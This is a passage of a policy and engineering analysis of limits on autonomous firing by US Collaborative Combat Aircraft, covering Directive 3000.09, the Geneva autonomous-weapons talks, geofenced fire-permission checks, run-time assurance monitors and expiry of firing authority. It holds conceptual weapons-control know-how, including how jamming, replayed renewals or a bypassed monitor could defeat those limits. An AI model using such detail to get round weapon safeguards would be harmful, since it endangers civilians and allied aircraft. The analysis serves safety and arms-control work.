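It is hard to say whether attacking a fighter 40 miles away counts as defence. In a contested fighter engagement zone, almost any enemy fighter is a potential threat to a CCA, so an officer who wanted to avoid the review could describe a sweep for enemy aircraft as self-defence. The best reply is that the exemption covers weapon systems "intended to be used" for defence, so officials judge the system's purpose rather than each shot. An aircraft that the Air Force buys to hunt enemy fighters does not fit that description well. A CCA that needed a pilot's approval for its attacks but could shoot down incoming missiles by itself would fit much better. Under the directive, the Pentagon's acquisition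 office must also require programmes to document any claim to an exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

Jamming also complicates the exemption for supervised weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption is meant for weapons that somebody is supervising, and jamming can prevent that. A lawyer could argue that a CCA still meets the definition when its link is down because its design has not changed, but that would be a poor reason to skip the review that the exemption waives. Even an exempt weapon must undergo testing and legal review and finish its engagements within the intended place and time.

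### The update that is overdue

On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No update had appeared publicly by 4 December, so the January 2023 version remains in force.

For a CCA, a new definition of "autonomous weapons" could matter more than a change to the rule on place and time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's definitions and points to a lack of agreement on what the term means as the department adds AI to more of its arsenal. If the department decided that a weapon confined to a zone, a time window and a list of aircraft types was semi-autonomous, bounded delegation would no longer need senior approval, even if the sentence about timeframes and geographic areas stayed unchanged.

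Most of the Pentagon's other decisions in 2026 have been about speed. On 30 September its head, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum setting up Project Agincourt, which aims to create a combatant command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office in charge will also try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. On 1 October the Army directed its staff to speed up a range of autonomous systems, including autonomous fires, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Two rounds of senior review are an obvious thing to cut for anyone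 trying to field weapons faster. Bloomberg also described a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April, but such doctrine covers how staffs choose and approve targets and does not replace the directive's requirements for weapon design.

Senator Ruben Gallego warned of friendly fire in a letter, and a Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would also authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. The National Law Review noted in October that only the Senate's version included this provision. It covers who would buy, test and run such systems, and would not change the directive's limits on their use.

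### What SIPRI and the Red Cross recommend

International humanitarian law already restricts attacks by any weapon. For instance, commanders must verify targets and cancel attacks that turn out to be unlawful. Treaty rules also limit how long some mines may stay active. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop this law, wants explicit limits on autonomous weapons as well.

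*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommended controls on what a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, its surroundings (such as keeping civilians away), and how people supervise it. In its own 2021 position, the ICRC called for limits on duration, geographical scope and scale so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack.

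The ICRC and the Pentagon differ most on that last condition. Under Directive 3000.09, a limit must match what the commander intended, while the ICRC wants it tight enough for a person to foresee and judge the attack. The notional authority covering a square 500 miles on each side for 12 hours can pass the Pentagon's test, but it would almost certainly fail the ICRC's, because no commander could know in the morning which aircraft would be in so large a space that afternoon. The smaller square for half an hour is much more likely to pass the ICRC's test, at least if controllers know who is inside when the period starts.

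In a working paper for the expert talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) proposed two additions to the text under discussion. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", like a tank or a fighter jet, and not civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use. An air-to-air CCA attacking military aircraft could probably comply with both. Under the second, it could not decide by itself to attack an airliner that the enemy was using to move troops.

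### The draft text from Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted "elements" of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. A CCA with a zone, a time window and a list of aircraft types would therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon under the draft and an autonomous weapon under US policy.

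The draft is more specific than the US directive about what to limit. States should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, its duration, its geographical scope and the number of autonomous engagements. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Under that rule, a CCA could not extend its own zone to follow a fleeing bomber. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.

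The cap on engagements has no counterpart in Directive 3000.09. The cap may add little for a single aircraft, since a notional CCA with four missiles can make at most four attacks before it lands. But 20 such aircraft sharing a zone could make 80 attacks under one authority, and limits on area and duration alone would not reduce that number.

The draft prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, but the measures on duration, area and perimeter are only things that states "should" do to ensure human judgment and control. The draft contains no figures, so here too a commander could choose a very large perimeter. The experts also worked on the understanding that no part of the draft had consensus until all of it did.

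The group adopted the final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It differs from the draft and may not keep the limits in the same form. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting. According to the UN's machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he mentioned a requirement for human control and judgment, including how people exercise it, but did not refer to duration or area. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but did not say which ones.

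### The 2026 review conference

The convention's parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 November to the morning of 21 November 2026. They agreed on a two-year process in which the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

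More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press. Ukraine, which uses large numbers of drones in its war, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Russia obstructed tighter restrictions by drawing out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to block an agreement.

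Austria argued for binding limits at the September meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that states need legal clarity and that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine international law, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss would settle nothing. Russia, which spoke earlier, argued in effect that existing law is sufficient. Its delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that there is no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Britain and China did not take either side as openly. Britain wanted a mandate that could command broad support, and China wanted one acceptable to all.

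Russia's main point, that humanitarian law applies, does not settle much because nobody at the talks disputed it. The disagreement is over whether that law is precise enough without written limits on matters such as area and duration. US policy gives some support to each side. The Pentagon wrote limits of place and time into its own rules without a treaty, which suggests that a government can accept such limits while rejecting a binding text. But the Pentagon can also rewrite those rules whenever it likes, and it is due to do so now under NSPM-11.

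Supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the convention, where no single state could block it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Russia regards discussion in other forums as counterproductive. A treaty concluded without the United States would not bind the US Air Force. The Air Force's CCAs would still be subject to general humanitarian law and to whatever version of Directive 3000.09 was then in force.

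## How could software turn a zone into a limit on firing?

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that can keep attacks within an intended time and area, but leaves the method to engineers. The software would have to store the zone as data and check every proposed shot against it before launch.

In a notional example, a commander delegates authority to a CCA to fire at enemy bombers from 14:00 to 16:00 inside a box of airspace that measures 30 nautical miles from west to east and 60 from south to north. The missile takes 60 seconds to reach its target, and the bombers fly at 600 knots, or 10 nautical miles a minute. A bomber flying due east therefore crosses a third of the box's width while the missile is in the air.

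### From the planner's screen to the aircraft

A planner who draws the box on a screen has to give the latitude and longitude of its corners, a floor and a ceiling, and a start and end time. The box also needs an identifier, so that later messages can refer to it, and a code for the type of zone, so that the receiving system applies the right rules. Altitudes and times need a reference, because 40,000 feet on a pressure altimeter differs from 40,000 feet measured by satellite navigation, and 14:00 local time may be 11:00 in universal time. A program would apply a three-hour mistake that a pilot would probably notice.

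Anduril's *Entity*, part of the public documentation for the company's Lattice software, shows roughly what such a record contains. Lattice stores a zone as a ring of corner positions, with optional inner rings that cut holes in it and an optional height that turns the flat shape into a block. Programmers can label the shape as a zone to stay in, a zone to keep out of, or an engagement zone. The documentation is written for outside developers connecting their own systems to Lattice and does not describe how a CCA's weapons software would store a zone.

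The staff's planning system converts the drawing into a formatted message, and the ground crew would load the order into the aircraft before take-off. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has tried something similar with bombs in its Golden Horde programme. A mission planner loaded constraints called rules of engagement into Small Diameter Bombs, which shared data by radio and chose among targets after release. The rules also specified what the bombs should do if they found no acceptable option (AFRL, 2022). For a CCA, the equivalent rule would be to hold fire.

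The zone can change after take-off. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that staffs may have updated the airspace control order as often as 12 times a day early in past large operations. If those updates came at even intervals, an uncrewed aircraft that lost its link for four hours would miss two of them. Numbering the amendments lets the software detect a missed one. If the aircraft holds version 3 and then receives version 5, it can hold fire until version 4 arrives. If the link fails for good after version 3, the software has no gap to detect, and the aircraft keeps using an outdated box until its authority to fire expires.

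Software can already adjust to a boundary that changes during flight, at least for navigation. ASDNews' *Shield AI's Hivemind Demos Flight on Destinus Hornet in 2-Month Integration* (2026), a company release, describes flights in Spain in which Hivemind rerouted a drone around geofenced areas, whose boundaries are held in software, as those areas changed while it was in the air. The flights did not involve firing.

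### An order format that lagged behind doctrine

US forces send the airspace control order in the United States Message Text Format, a standard that fixes the fields and codes a message may contain. According to Fillman and DeFore, writing for the ALSA Center, the services redefined the kill box in 2005 and assumed that their command systems would be updated to match. The agency that maintains the format added a code for it, KILLBX, in the 2006 edition. But the Theater Battle Management Core System, which produces the order, stayed on the 2004 edition, which was based on 2003 doctrine. The Air Force decided in 2007 to replace that system and stopped giving it enough money for such upgrades. In April 2022 the replacement had still not entered service.

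The 2014 and 2018 kill box manuals contained instructions that the digital systems could not carry out. Staffs used local workarounds, and nobody noticed the problem until a review in 2020.

Human crews can cope with a workaround because somebody briefs them on it, but a machine that read the order literally would have only the code. Suppose a staff had no code for a kill box and entered it as a restricted operations zone. Software that followed doctrine would treat the zone as airspace reserved for another activity and hold fire, which would miss a target but harm nobody. A programmer might then change the software to treat that type of zone as a kill box. If another staff used the same code for a refuelling track, the software would treat the tanker's airspace as open for attack.

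The services tested a standard layout for kill boxes on their command systems in December 2021, and Fillman and DeFore recommend listing every kill box on the order or an update to it. But the test confirmed that people still had to track by hand whether each box was open to fires and to aircraft. An aircraft that loaded the order would have had each box's position and hours but not its current status.

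The fighter engagement zone, an older measure, may not have this problem. But a new type of zone for delegated fire would need a new code, and every system that handled the order would have to interpret that code the same way. Fillman and DeFore write that "any assumed, and not tested, digital linkage represents risk to the joint force."

### The check before each shot

Once the aircraft holds the zone, its software can test each proposed shot against five conditions:

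Permission to fire = W ∧ T ∧ P ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬V

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". W is true if the clock is within the engagement window, T if the target is of a permitted type, and P if the relevant positions are inside the permitted zone. R is true if a restrictive zone applies, and V if the aircraft has received a revocation.

Because the conditions are joined with "and", a target that fails one cannot make up for it by doing well on another. Mission autonomy software might favour a shot at a valuable bomber flying just outside the box, despite the risks, but the check would block the shot however valuable the bomber was. The aircraft may attack a target that passes, but the software can still decline the shot for tactical reasons.

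The window has to cover the missile's flight as well as its launch. In the notional box, where authority ends at 16:00, a missile with a one-minute flight fired at 15:59:30 would arrive at 16:00:30. The software should therefore check that the predicted time of impact is no later than the end of the window, which makes 15:59 the last moment to fire.

Such a check would be useful even under the Air Force's present policy, in which a person decides on every release. That person's approval would become a sixth condition. If a pilot took 30 seconds to approve a shot and the bomber left the box in the meantime, the check would block the shot.

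### Which position has to be inside

Condition P is ambiguous, because the shooter, the target and the point of impact can be in different places. On land this hardly matters for most targets, since a truck driving at 15 knots moves only a quarter of a mile in 60 seconds. In the air, the choice changes which aircraft the CCA may attack:

- If only the shooter must be inside, a CCA near the eastern edge could fire at a bomber 20 miles beyond it. The boundary would then limit where the CCA flew and hardly limit what it attacked.
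- If only the target must be inside at launch, the CCA could fire at a bomber four miles short of the eastern edge and flying east. The missile would reach it six miles outside the box.
- If only the point of impact must be inside, the CCA could fire at a bomber six miles west of the box and flying east, which would be four miles inside when the missile arrived. The bomber might still have turned away, and the commander never authorised an attack on aircraft out there.

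Anduril's documentation comes closest to the target rule. It describes an engagement zone as allowing the engagement of an object that "comes within the zone of another entity". The doctrine for fighter engagement zones does not specify which of the three positions counts.

The safest rule requires all three to be inside. It rules out some shots, including one at a bomber about to enter the box. It also depends on a prediction that may be wrong if the target turns after launch, so the check would need a containment margin inside the boundary.

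Even then, the missile could pass through closed airspace on its way. Suppose staff close a strip 10 miles deep across the middle of the box for a relief flight, with the CCA south of the strip and the bomber north of it. A missile fired at the bomber would cross the strip, so the software has to test the whole path. It also has to test the missile's height along that path, since a long-range missile may climb above the ceiling of the box.

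### Why restrictions must override permissions

The closed strip lies inside a box that is otherwise open, so a permission and a restriction cover the same airspace at the same time. Software needs a fixed rule for such conflicts. Always following the newest message would be dangerous, because if staff closed the strip at 14:30 and reissued the whole box at 14:35 to correct its ceiling, the correction would accidentally reopen the strip.

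If restrictions always override permissions, the order of the messages does not matter, and adding a restriction can never make a new shot possible. Staff can then close airspace quickly without checking how the change interacts with every permission in force.

Under this rule, an enemy who learned where the restrictive zones were could shelter in them. Doctrine sometimes allows fire into restricted areas once somebody has coordinated it, so a person could clear a particular shot by sending a message that identifies it. The software should not infer such an exception itself.

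### Why missing data must mean "do not fire"

The last two conditions in the formula are negative, and a missing message can make a negative condition true by accident. If the aircraft has received no list of restrictive zones, a simple program finds no restriction that applies. If an enemy is jamming the link, the aircraft receives no revocation, even if the commander has sent one. The table shows how each condition can fail in this way and gives a safer form of it.

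| Condition | How missing data could allow a shot | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Window | A blank end time leaves the zone open indefinitely | Hold fire unless the start time, end time and clock are all valid |
| Target type | An unidentified aircraft passes because it is on no list of friendly or civil types | Hold fire unless the type is on the permitted list |
| Position | The software skips the height test when the target's altitude is missing | Hold fire unless every position is complete and recent |
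| Restrictions | An empty list shows no restriction | Hold fire unless the list is complete and up to date |
| Revocation | Silence counts as consent | Require recent confirmation that the authority still stands |

The safer form of the revocation condition amounts to renewable authority, because an aircraft that hears nothing for long enough must stop firing.

Data stores built for other purposes can handle zones unsafely. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, Lattice deletes an entry when its expiry time passes. This suits a permission, because the authority to fire in the notional box would end with the box at 16:00. A restriction deleted on schedule, however, would leave a tanker unprotected if the tanker stayed late. Developers can mark a zone as permanent, but after a service restart Lattice restores even a permanent entry only if somebody has republished it in the previous five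 minutes. Lattice also places a polygon corner with no altitude on the ground, so a zone drawn entirely with such corners would contain no aircraft, whether it was meant to permit firing or to prevent it.

These are reasonable choices for a shared map, and Anduril tells developers that their code must handle missing components. A designer using such a store for weapons would need a separate record of which restrictions should exist, so that the aircraft could hold fire if one went missing.

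### A small monitor that can block the shot

Engineers cannot test mission autonomy software in every situation it might meet, particularly if machine learning produced part of it. Run-time assurance addresses this by adding a small, separately tested monitor that can overrule the complex software while it runs. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, presents it as an alternative to proving the complex software safe at the design stage. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity".

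Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the parts of such a system. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function when the monitor finds any. For a CCA's weapons, the sequence might be:

1. The mission autonomy software proposes a launch and supplies the target's track and type.
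2. The input manager compares that track with other sources, such as a crewed fighter's radar.
3. The monitor tests the five conditions.
4. The switch passes the launch command to the missile or blocks it. If it blocks the command, the aircraft holds fire.

Monitoring weapons is easier than monitoring flight in one respect, because holding fire doesn't require a recovery function like the one needed to fly an aircraft clear of a mountain. The timing is stricter, though. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one design in which the monitor watches the whole aircraft and another in which it watches the complex software's commands. A weapons monitor has to check the commands, because watching the aircraft would reveal a bad launch only after the missile had gone.

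The monitor must also meet the same standard of assurance as the function it guards. If a mistaken launch counts as a catastrophic failure, the monitor needs the most demanding level of development and testing, which is feasible only if the monitor stays small.

Civil drones provide the closest precedent. Nagarajan and colleagues list area of operation, altitude and duration among the limits that run-time assurance can enforce, and European rules scale the requirements on a drone to the risks of its mission. At NASA, Ancel, Moore and colleagues examined run-time assurance for autonomous urban flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (2024).

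Checking whether a drone is inside a polygon takes little arithmetic. A common method draws a straight line from the drone's position past the edge of the map and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside, and an even number, including zero, means it is outside. A line running east from a point inside the notional box crosses one side, and a line running east from a point directly west of the box crosses two. The method also works for polygons with holes. Programmers need a rule for points exactly on an edge, which a cautious designer would treat as outside.

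A civil geofence checks the drone's own position, which the drone measures continuously. A weapons monitor has to do the same calculation using a prediction of where another aircraft will be in one minute, and that aircraft may be trying to avoid detection.

The monitor also has to be placed where a fault cannot bypass it. In the first Golden Horde flight test, the bombs detected a GPS jammer, correctly determined from their preloaded rules that it was not the most important target, and identified the two targets that were. But the weapons had an improper software load, so the guidance commands never reached the navigation system and the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead. AFRL (2021) reported that the final test in May 2021, with six bombs from two F-16s, met its three objectives.

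A similar fault on a CCA could cut the monitor off from the missile. If the missile launches unless the monitor sends a stop signal, the fault removes the limit. If the missile needs a release signal from the monitor to launch, the fault just prevents the shot.

It also matters who owns the monitor. During the February 2026 flight of the YFQ-44A, control passed from Hivemind to Anduril's own software, and both ran the same test tasks, according to Aerospace America (2026). A monitor built into either product would have stopped monitoring the aircraft when the other took over. The Air Force could avoid this by keeping one monitor on the aircraft, separate from any supplier's mission autonomy software.

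### What companies claim and what tests have shown

Public descriptions of the three CCA software products, Hivemind, Lattice and Sidekick, emphasise limits and human supervision. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) that Hivemind's independent monitors keep its behaviour within predefined limits, even under degraded conditions. He described Lattice as proposing actions without authorising lethal force. In the second part, *Compliance by Design II* (2026), he wrote that Sidekick carries out tasks only within the bounds of the operator's intent. He also warned that proprietary algorithms limit government scrutiny and that jamming makes the software harder to validate.

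Tests of Hivemind's monitor have covered flight safety. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), an account by a Shield AI engineering director, defines the monitor's job as making sure that the software's commands do not endanger the flight, and describes three tests in 2025. In June a Cessna 170 carried the ground-collision monitor, which issued "pull up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August Hivemind steered a radio-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. In November a light aircraft tested separation from other traffic in four kinds of encounter. Shield AI designed the monitor for aircraft up to the size of a CCA, but these tests did not involve a jet or a weapon.

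The best evidence about Lattice is the missile shot in July 2026. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes an Anduril executive as saying that Lattice received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and it fired "as instructed". In its preparations, the Air Force had also checked that the platform executed operators' commands precisely, both on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force, and on the YFQ-42A, according to Rogoway. This is evidence that the aircraft carries out orders, but a test of a firing limit would have to order a shot that broke the limit and show that the aircraft did not fire.

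Sidekick's public record is similar. Mako's account of its four-hour flight in February does not mention a refused command. Little is public about the October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The Air Force did not disclose the simulated combat tasks or identify the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

The Air Force's experiments come closer to a limit on firing. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers use two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCAs. The drones' software has ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It has flown one-on-one interceptions beyond visual range, and in a later exercise two XQ-58s flew alongside an F-15E and an F-16. Major Trent McMullen, who leads the work, told a conference in June 2026 that his teams made the autonomous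 agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, request permission before taking simulated shots.

These experiments indicate that testers can require software to ask permission even when nobody wrote its tactics by hand. McMullen did not say how often people refused, or whether a separate monitor enforced the rule. Because a person gave the permission, the experiments provide little evidence of how well a zone and a time limit would do the same job.

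### What the monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce the box without knowing whether it is in the right place. If a planner types the wrong latitude, the monitor will hold the aircraft to the wrong box just as accurately. If an airliner leaves its route and enters the box at 14:30, the monitor will not close the airspace unless somebody sends a restriction.

The monitor also cannot verify that a target is what the software says it is. Suppose the mission autonomy software mistakes the airliner for a bomber. The time is within the window, the reported type is on the list, every position is well inside the boundary, no restriction applies and no revocation has arrived, so all five conditions hold and the monitor passes the command.

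Separate testing does not solve this, because the monitor depends on the software it is guarding for some of its inputs. It can get the time from its own clock and its position from separate navigation equipment, and it can compare the target's position with another sensor's reading. But the target's type may come only from the mission autonomy software, in which case condition T checks only whether the reported type is on the list, not whether it is correct. Designers could add a rule that blocks a shot at any aircraft sending a civil transponder code, but that would protect this airliner only if its transponder was working.

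## When should the authority to fire expire?

Software can enforce a closing time, but a person has to choose the time and may regret the choice before it arrives. In the notional example, the CCA may fire at enemy bombers inside its box of airspace from 14:00 to 16:00. Just after 14:00, the commander learns that an ally's bombers, the same model as the enemy's, will cross the box that afternoon. The commander wants to withdraw the authority, but the link to the aircraft is down. How long the aircraft can keep firing depends on the expiry rule in its software.

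### Three expiry rules

Under a fixed window, the authority ends at 16:00, and only a message from the commander can end it sooner. Staff can publish that time in the airspace control order so other airspace users can plan around it, and the aircraft needs no link to comply. But if the link stays down all afternoon, a revocation never arrives, and the aircraft can keep acting on the authority for up to 120 minutes after the commander withdraws it.

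Under renewable authority, the commander authorizes the aircraft to fire for 10 minutes at a time, and headquarters keeps sending new grants for as long as the commander wants the attacks to continue. To withdraw the authority, the staff stop sending grants, and it expires within 10 minutes. Jamming cannot prevent this because no message has to reach the aircraft.

If authority expires on lost link, the aircraft holds fire as soon as its software detects that it is out of contact. If the controlling station sends a signal every five seconds and the software treats three missed signals as a lost link, the aircraft can still fire for about 15 seconds after losing contact, even if the operator has withdrawn its authority.

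Expiry on lost link resembles renewable authority with a very short interval. Unlike a renewal, though, a routine signal shows only that a radio is working, not that somebody still wants the authority to stand. The difference matters when several links separate the commander from the aircraft. Suppose headquarters directs an F-22, whose pilot directs the CCA over a short-range link. If headquarters loses contact with the F-22, a CCA that checks only the short-range link will keep its authority even if the commander withdraws it.

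Renewals therefore have to come from whoever can withdraw the authority, and relays should be able to pass them on but not create them. Each renewal also needs a serial number, an expiry time and a code that proves who sent it. Otherwise an enemy could record a renewal at 14:10 and rebroadcast it at 14:30 to keep the CCA firing at the ally's bombers.

### The price of a short interval

An aircraft that stops firing when it hears nothing will also stop when the commander still wants it to fire. Suppose, again notionally, that link outages last 15 minutes on average and are exponentially distributed, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that last longer than T minutes is then:

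share = e^(−T/15)

When T = 10 minutes, the grant expires before the link returns in 51% of outages. The aircraft must then hold fire for another 15 minutes on average. The table applies the same formula to other intervals, assuming that a grant arrived just before the outage began.

| Rule | Longest that withdrawn authority can survive | Outages that force the aircraft to hold fire | Average firing time lost per outage |
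|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed two-hour window | 120 minutes | None | None |
| Renewable every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 14% | 2 minutes |
| Renewable every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 51% | 8 minutes |
| Expiry after 15 seconds of lost link | 15 seconds | 98% | Nearly 15 minutes |

These figures depend on when headquarters renews the grant. If it sends each 10-minute grant only as the last one runs out, most outages begin partway through a grant, and 73% outlast the time left on it. Sending a fresh 10-minute grant every minute lowers that to about 53%, and authority that headquarters withdraws still expires within 10 minutes.

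Random outages almost never produce the fixed window's worst case, because on these figures only about one outage in 3,000 lasts two hours. A commander who changes their mind during an ordinary outage waits 15 minutes on average for the link to return, then sends the revocation.

Jamming is different because an enemy can keep it up for as long as the jammer survives. If jamming began at 14:00 and lasted two hours, an aircraft with a fixed window could fire throughout, but one with 10-minute grants would have to hold fire for the last 110 minutes. An enemy who worked out the interval could start jamming 10 minutes before sending in bombers.

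Renewable authority is therefore most useful in the same situation where it has the greatest drawbacks, and the right interval depends on which mistake the commander fears more. Where airliners or allies may appear, losing a shot at a bomber is probably less harmful than shooting down the wrong aircraft. Even a 10-minute interval is long there, since an airliner could cross the width of the box in under four minutes. Over an ocean that civil traffic has left, a commander could justify a much longer interval. The rules also work well together, with a fixed window as the outer limit and renewals inside it.

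### Missiles in the air at closing time

A missile with a one-minute flight must leave the aircraft by 15:59 to arrive before the window closes at 16:00. Under renewable authority, the aircraft loses that minute from every grant it cannot renew. A 10-minute grant allows nine minutes of launches, and 55% of the notional outages last longer than that. Longer flights lose more time. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) puts the flight of some cruise missiles at up to several hours, so a long-range shot might not fit inside a two-hour window.

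The one-minute flight time is also a prediction. If the bomber turns away, the missile may chase it for longer and arrive after 16:00. A stricter designer would count back from the longest time the missile can fly under guidance. If a notional missile's battery lasts 90 seconds, the latest launch time would be 15:58:30.

Whether a missile can be recalled after launch depends on the weapon. According to Scharre and Horowitz, operators can retarget the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight through a link to it, but nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile. In their example of air combat beyond visual range, the pilot cannot recall or control the missile after firing it.

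Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an unlawful attack. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats the article's rules on precautions as customary law that binds every state. Jensen accepts that some attacks can't be cancelled after launch, so attackers must keep checking that the attack is lawful until then. He also argues that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from their own sensors or from outside.

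If a missile has a link, the reason for stopping should determine whether to abort it. A missile that will arrive a few seconds after 16:00 is still chasing the bomber the commander wanted destroyed, and aborting it could drop debris on people below. If the bomber turns out to be the ally's, the missile should be aborted whatever the time. The decision is harder when the window closes because a tanker is due in the box at 16:00. Even a slightly late missile could then endanger the tanker, which is a good reason to use the stricter launch time.

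### Clock error

If the aircraft's clock is two minutes slow, it will read 15:59 when the true time is 16:01, and the last missile will arrive at 16:02. Ordinary drift is too small to matter, because a clock accurate to one part in a million drifts by less than a hundredth of a second in two hours. Larger errors are more likely to come from setting the clock wrong on the ground, or from false satellite signals if the aircraft gets its time from satellite navigation.

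If each grant starts a 10-minute countdown when it arrives, the aircraft and headquarters don't have to agree on the time. But a grant that sits in a relay for eight minutes would then expire eight minutes late. The software can use both a countdown and a stated expiry time, and end the authority to fire at whichever comes first. Once a grant expires, the software should keep the aircraft from firing until a person sends a new one, even if the clock jumps back from 16:03 to 15:50.

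### Self-defence after expiry

Suppose that at 16:05 the CCA is on its way home and an enemy fighter launches a missile at it. The aircraft can still turn, jam the missile's radar and release decoys, because none of these is an attack. Shooting down the missile means firing a weapon, but at a target with nobody aboard, so a commander could reasonably grant separate authority for that, valid until the aircraft lands.

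Shooting at the fighter is harder to justify. A human pilot would be protecting a life, but the CCA has no crew, and misidentifying the other aircraft could kill someone. The Air Force might lose an expensive jet by holding fire, but it can decide in advance to accept that loss. If the CCA is escorting an F-22, the F-22's pilot may be close enough to approve the shot over a short-range link.

A broad exception for self-defence would also make the time limit ineffective. A CCA that stays in the box after 16:00 will probably be shot at, and if that restores its authority to fire, it can go on fighting until it runs out of fuel. The software should therefore stop the aircraft from firing at 16:00 and also fly it out of the box.

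### Who may extend the window

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement in time must end it or get further operator input, so someone needs the authority to extend the time limit. The F-22 pilot is the obvious choice because they have the best view of the fight, but they may not know why the window ends at 16:00. If a tanker is due in the box then, the staff who manage the airspace will know.

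A workable rule would let anyone supervising the aircraft end its authority early, but let only the headquarters that issued the authority extend it. The software should never extend its own time limit.

Renewals could easily become routine. A two-hour window takes 12 grants of 10 minutes. If 20 CCAs each needed their own, one officer would make 240 decisions, or one every 30 seconds, and would soon approve them without looking, or ask for a program to do it. An automatic renewal shows only that the transmitter works, so the authority would in effect expire only when the link was lost. A single grant could cover all 20 aircraft, but then a refusal would stop the whole group, and officers might hesitate to refuse.

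Headquarters can guard against this by setting a final time limit that no renewal can extend and by counting refusals. If officers have approved several thousand renewals and refused none, they may not be weighing each request.

### Naval mines and the one-hour rule

States have agreed on expiry rules for unattended weapons since at least 1907. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* allows them to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, only if the mines become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Because the hour starts when control ends rather than when the mine is laid, the rule is an early form of expiry on lost link with a grace period. If a CCA had the same one-hour limit, fewer than 2% of the notional outages would last long enough to end its authority to fire.

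The convention also ties expiry to events. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed. In all these cases the expiry is built into the weapon, so it works even if the navy that used the weapon has sailed away or lost the war.

For anchored mines that stay in place, the negotiators accepted a promise that belligerents would "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", without specifying how long. Belligerents that stop watching the mines must warn shipping as soon as military needs permit. A time limit that depends on belligerents' actions is much looser than one built into the mine.

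Governments without mines that met the convention's design rules only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The convention applies only when every belligerent is a party to it. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law.

### Land mines and failure rates

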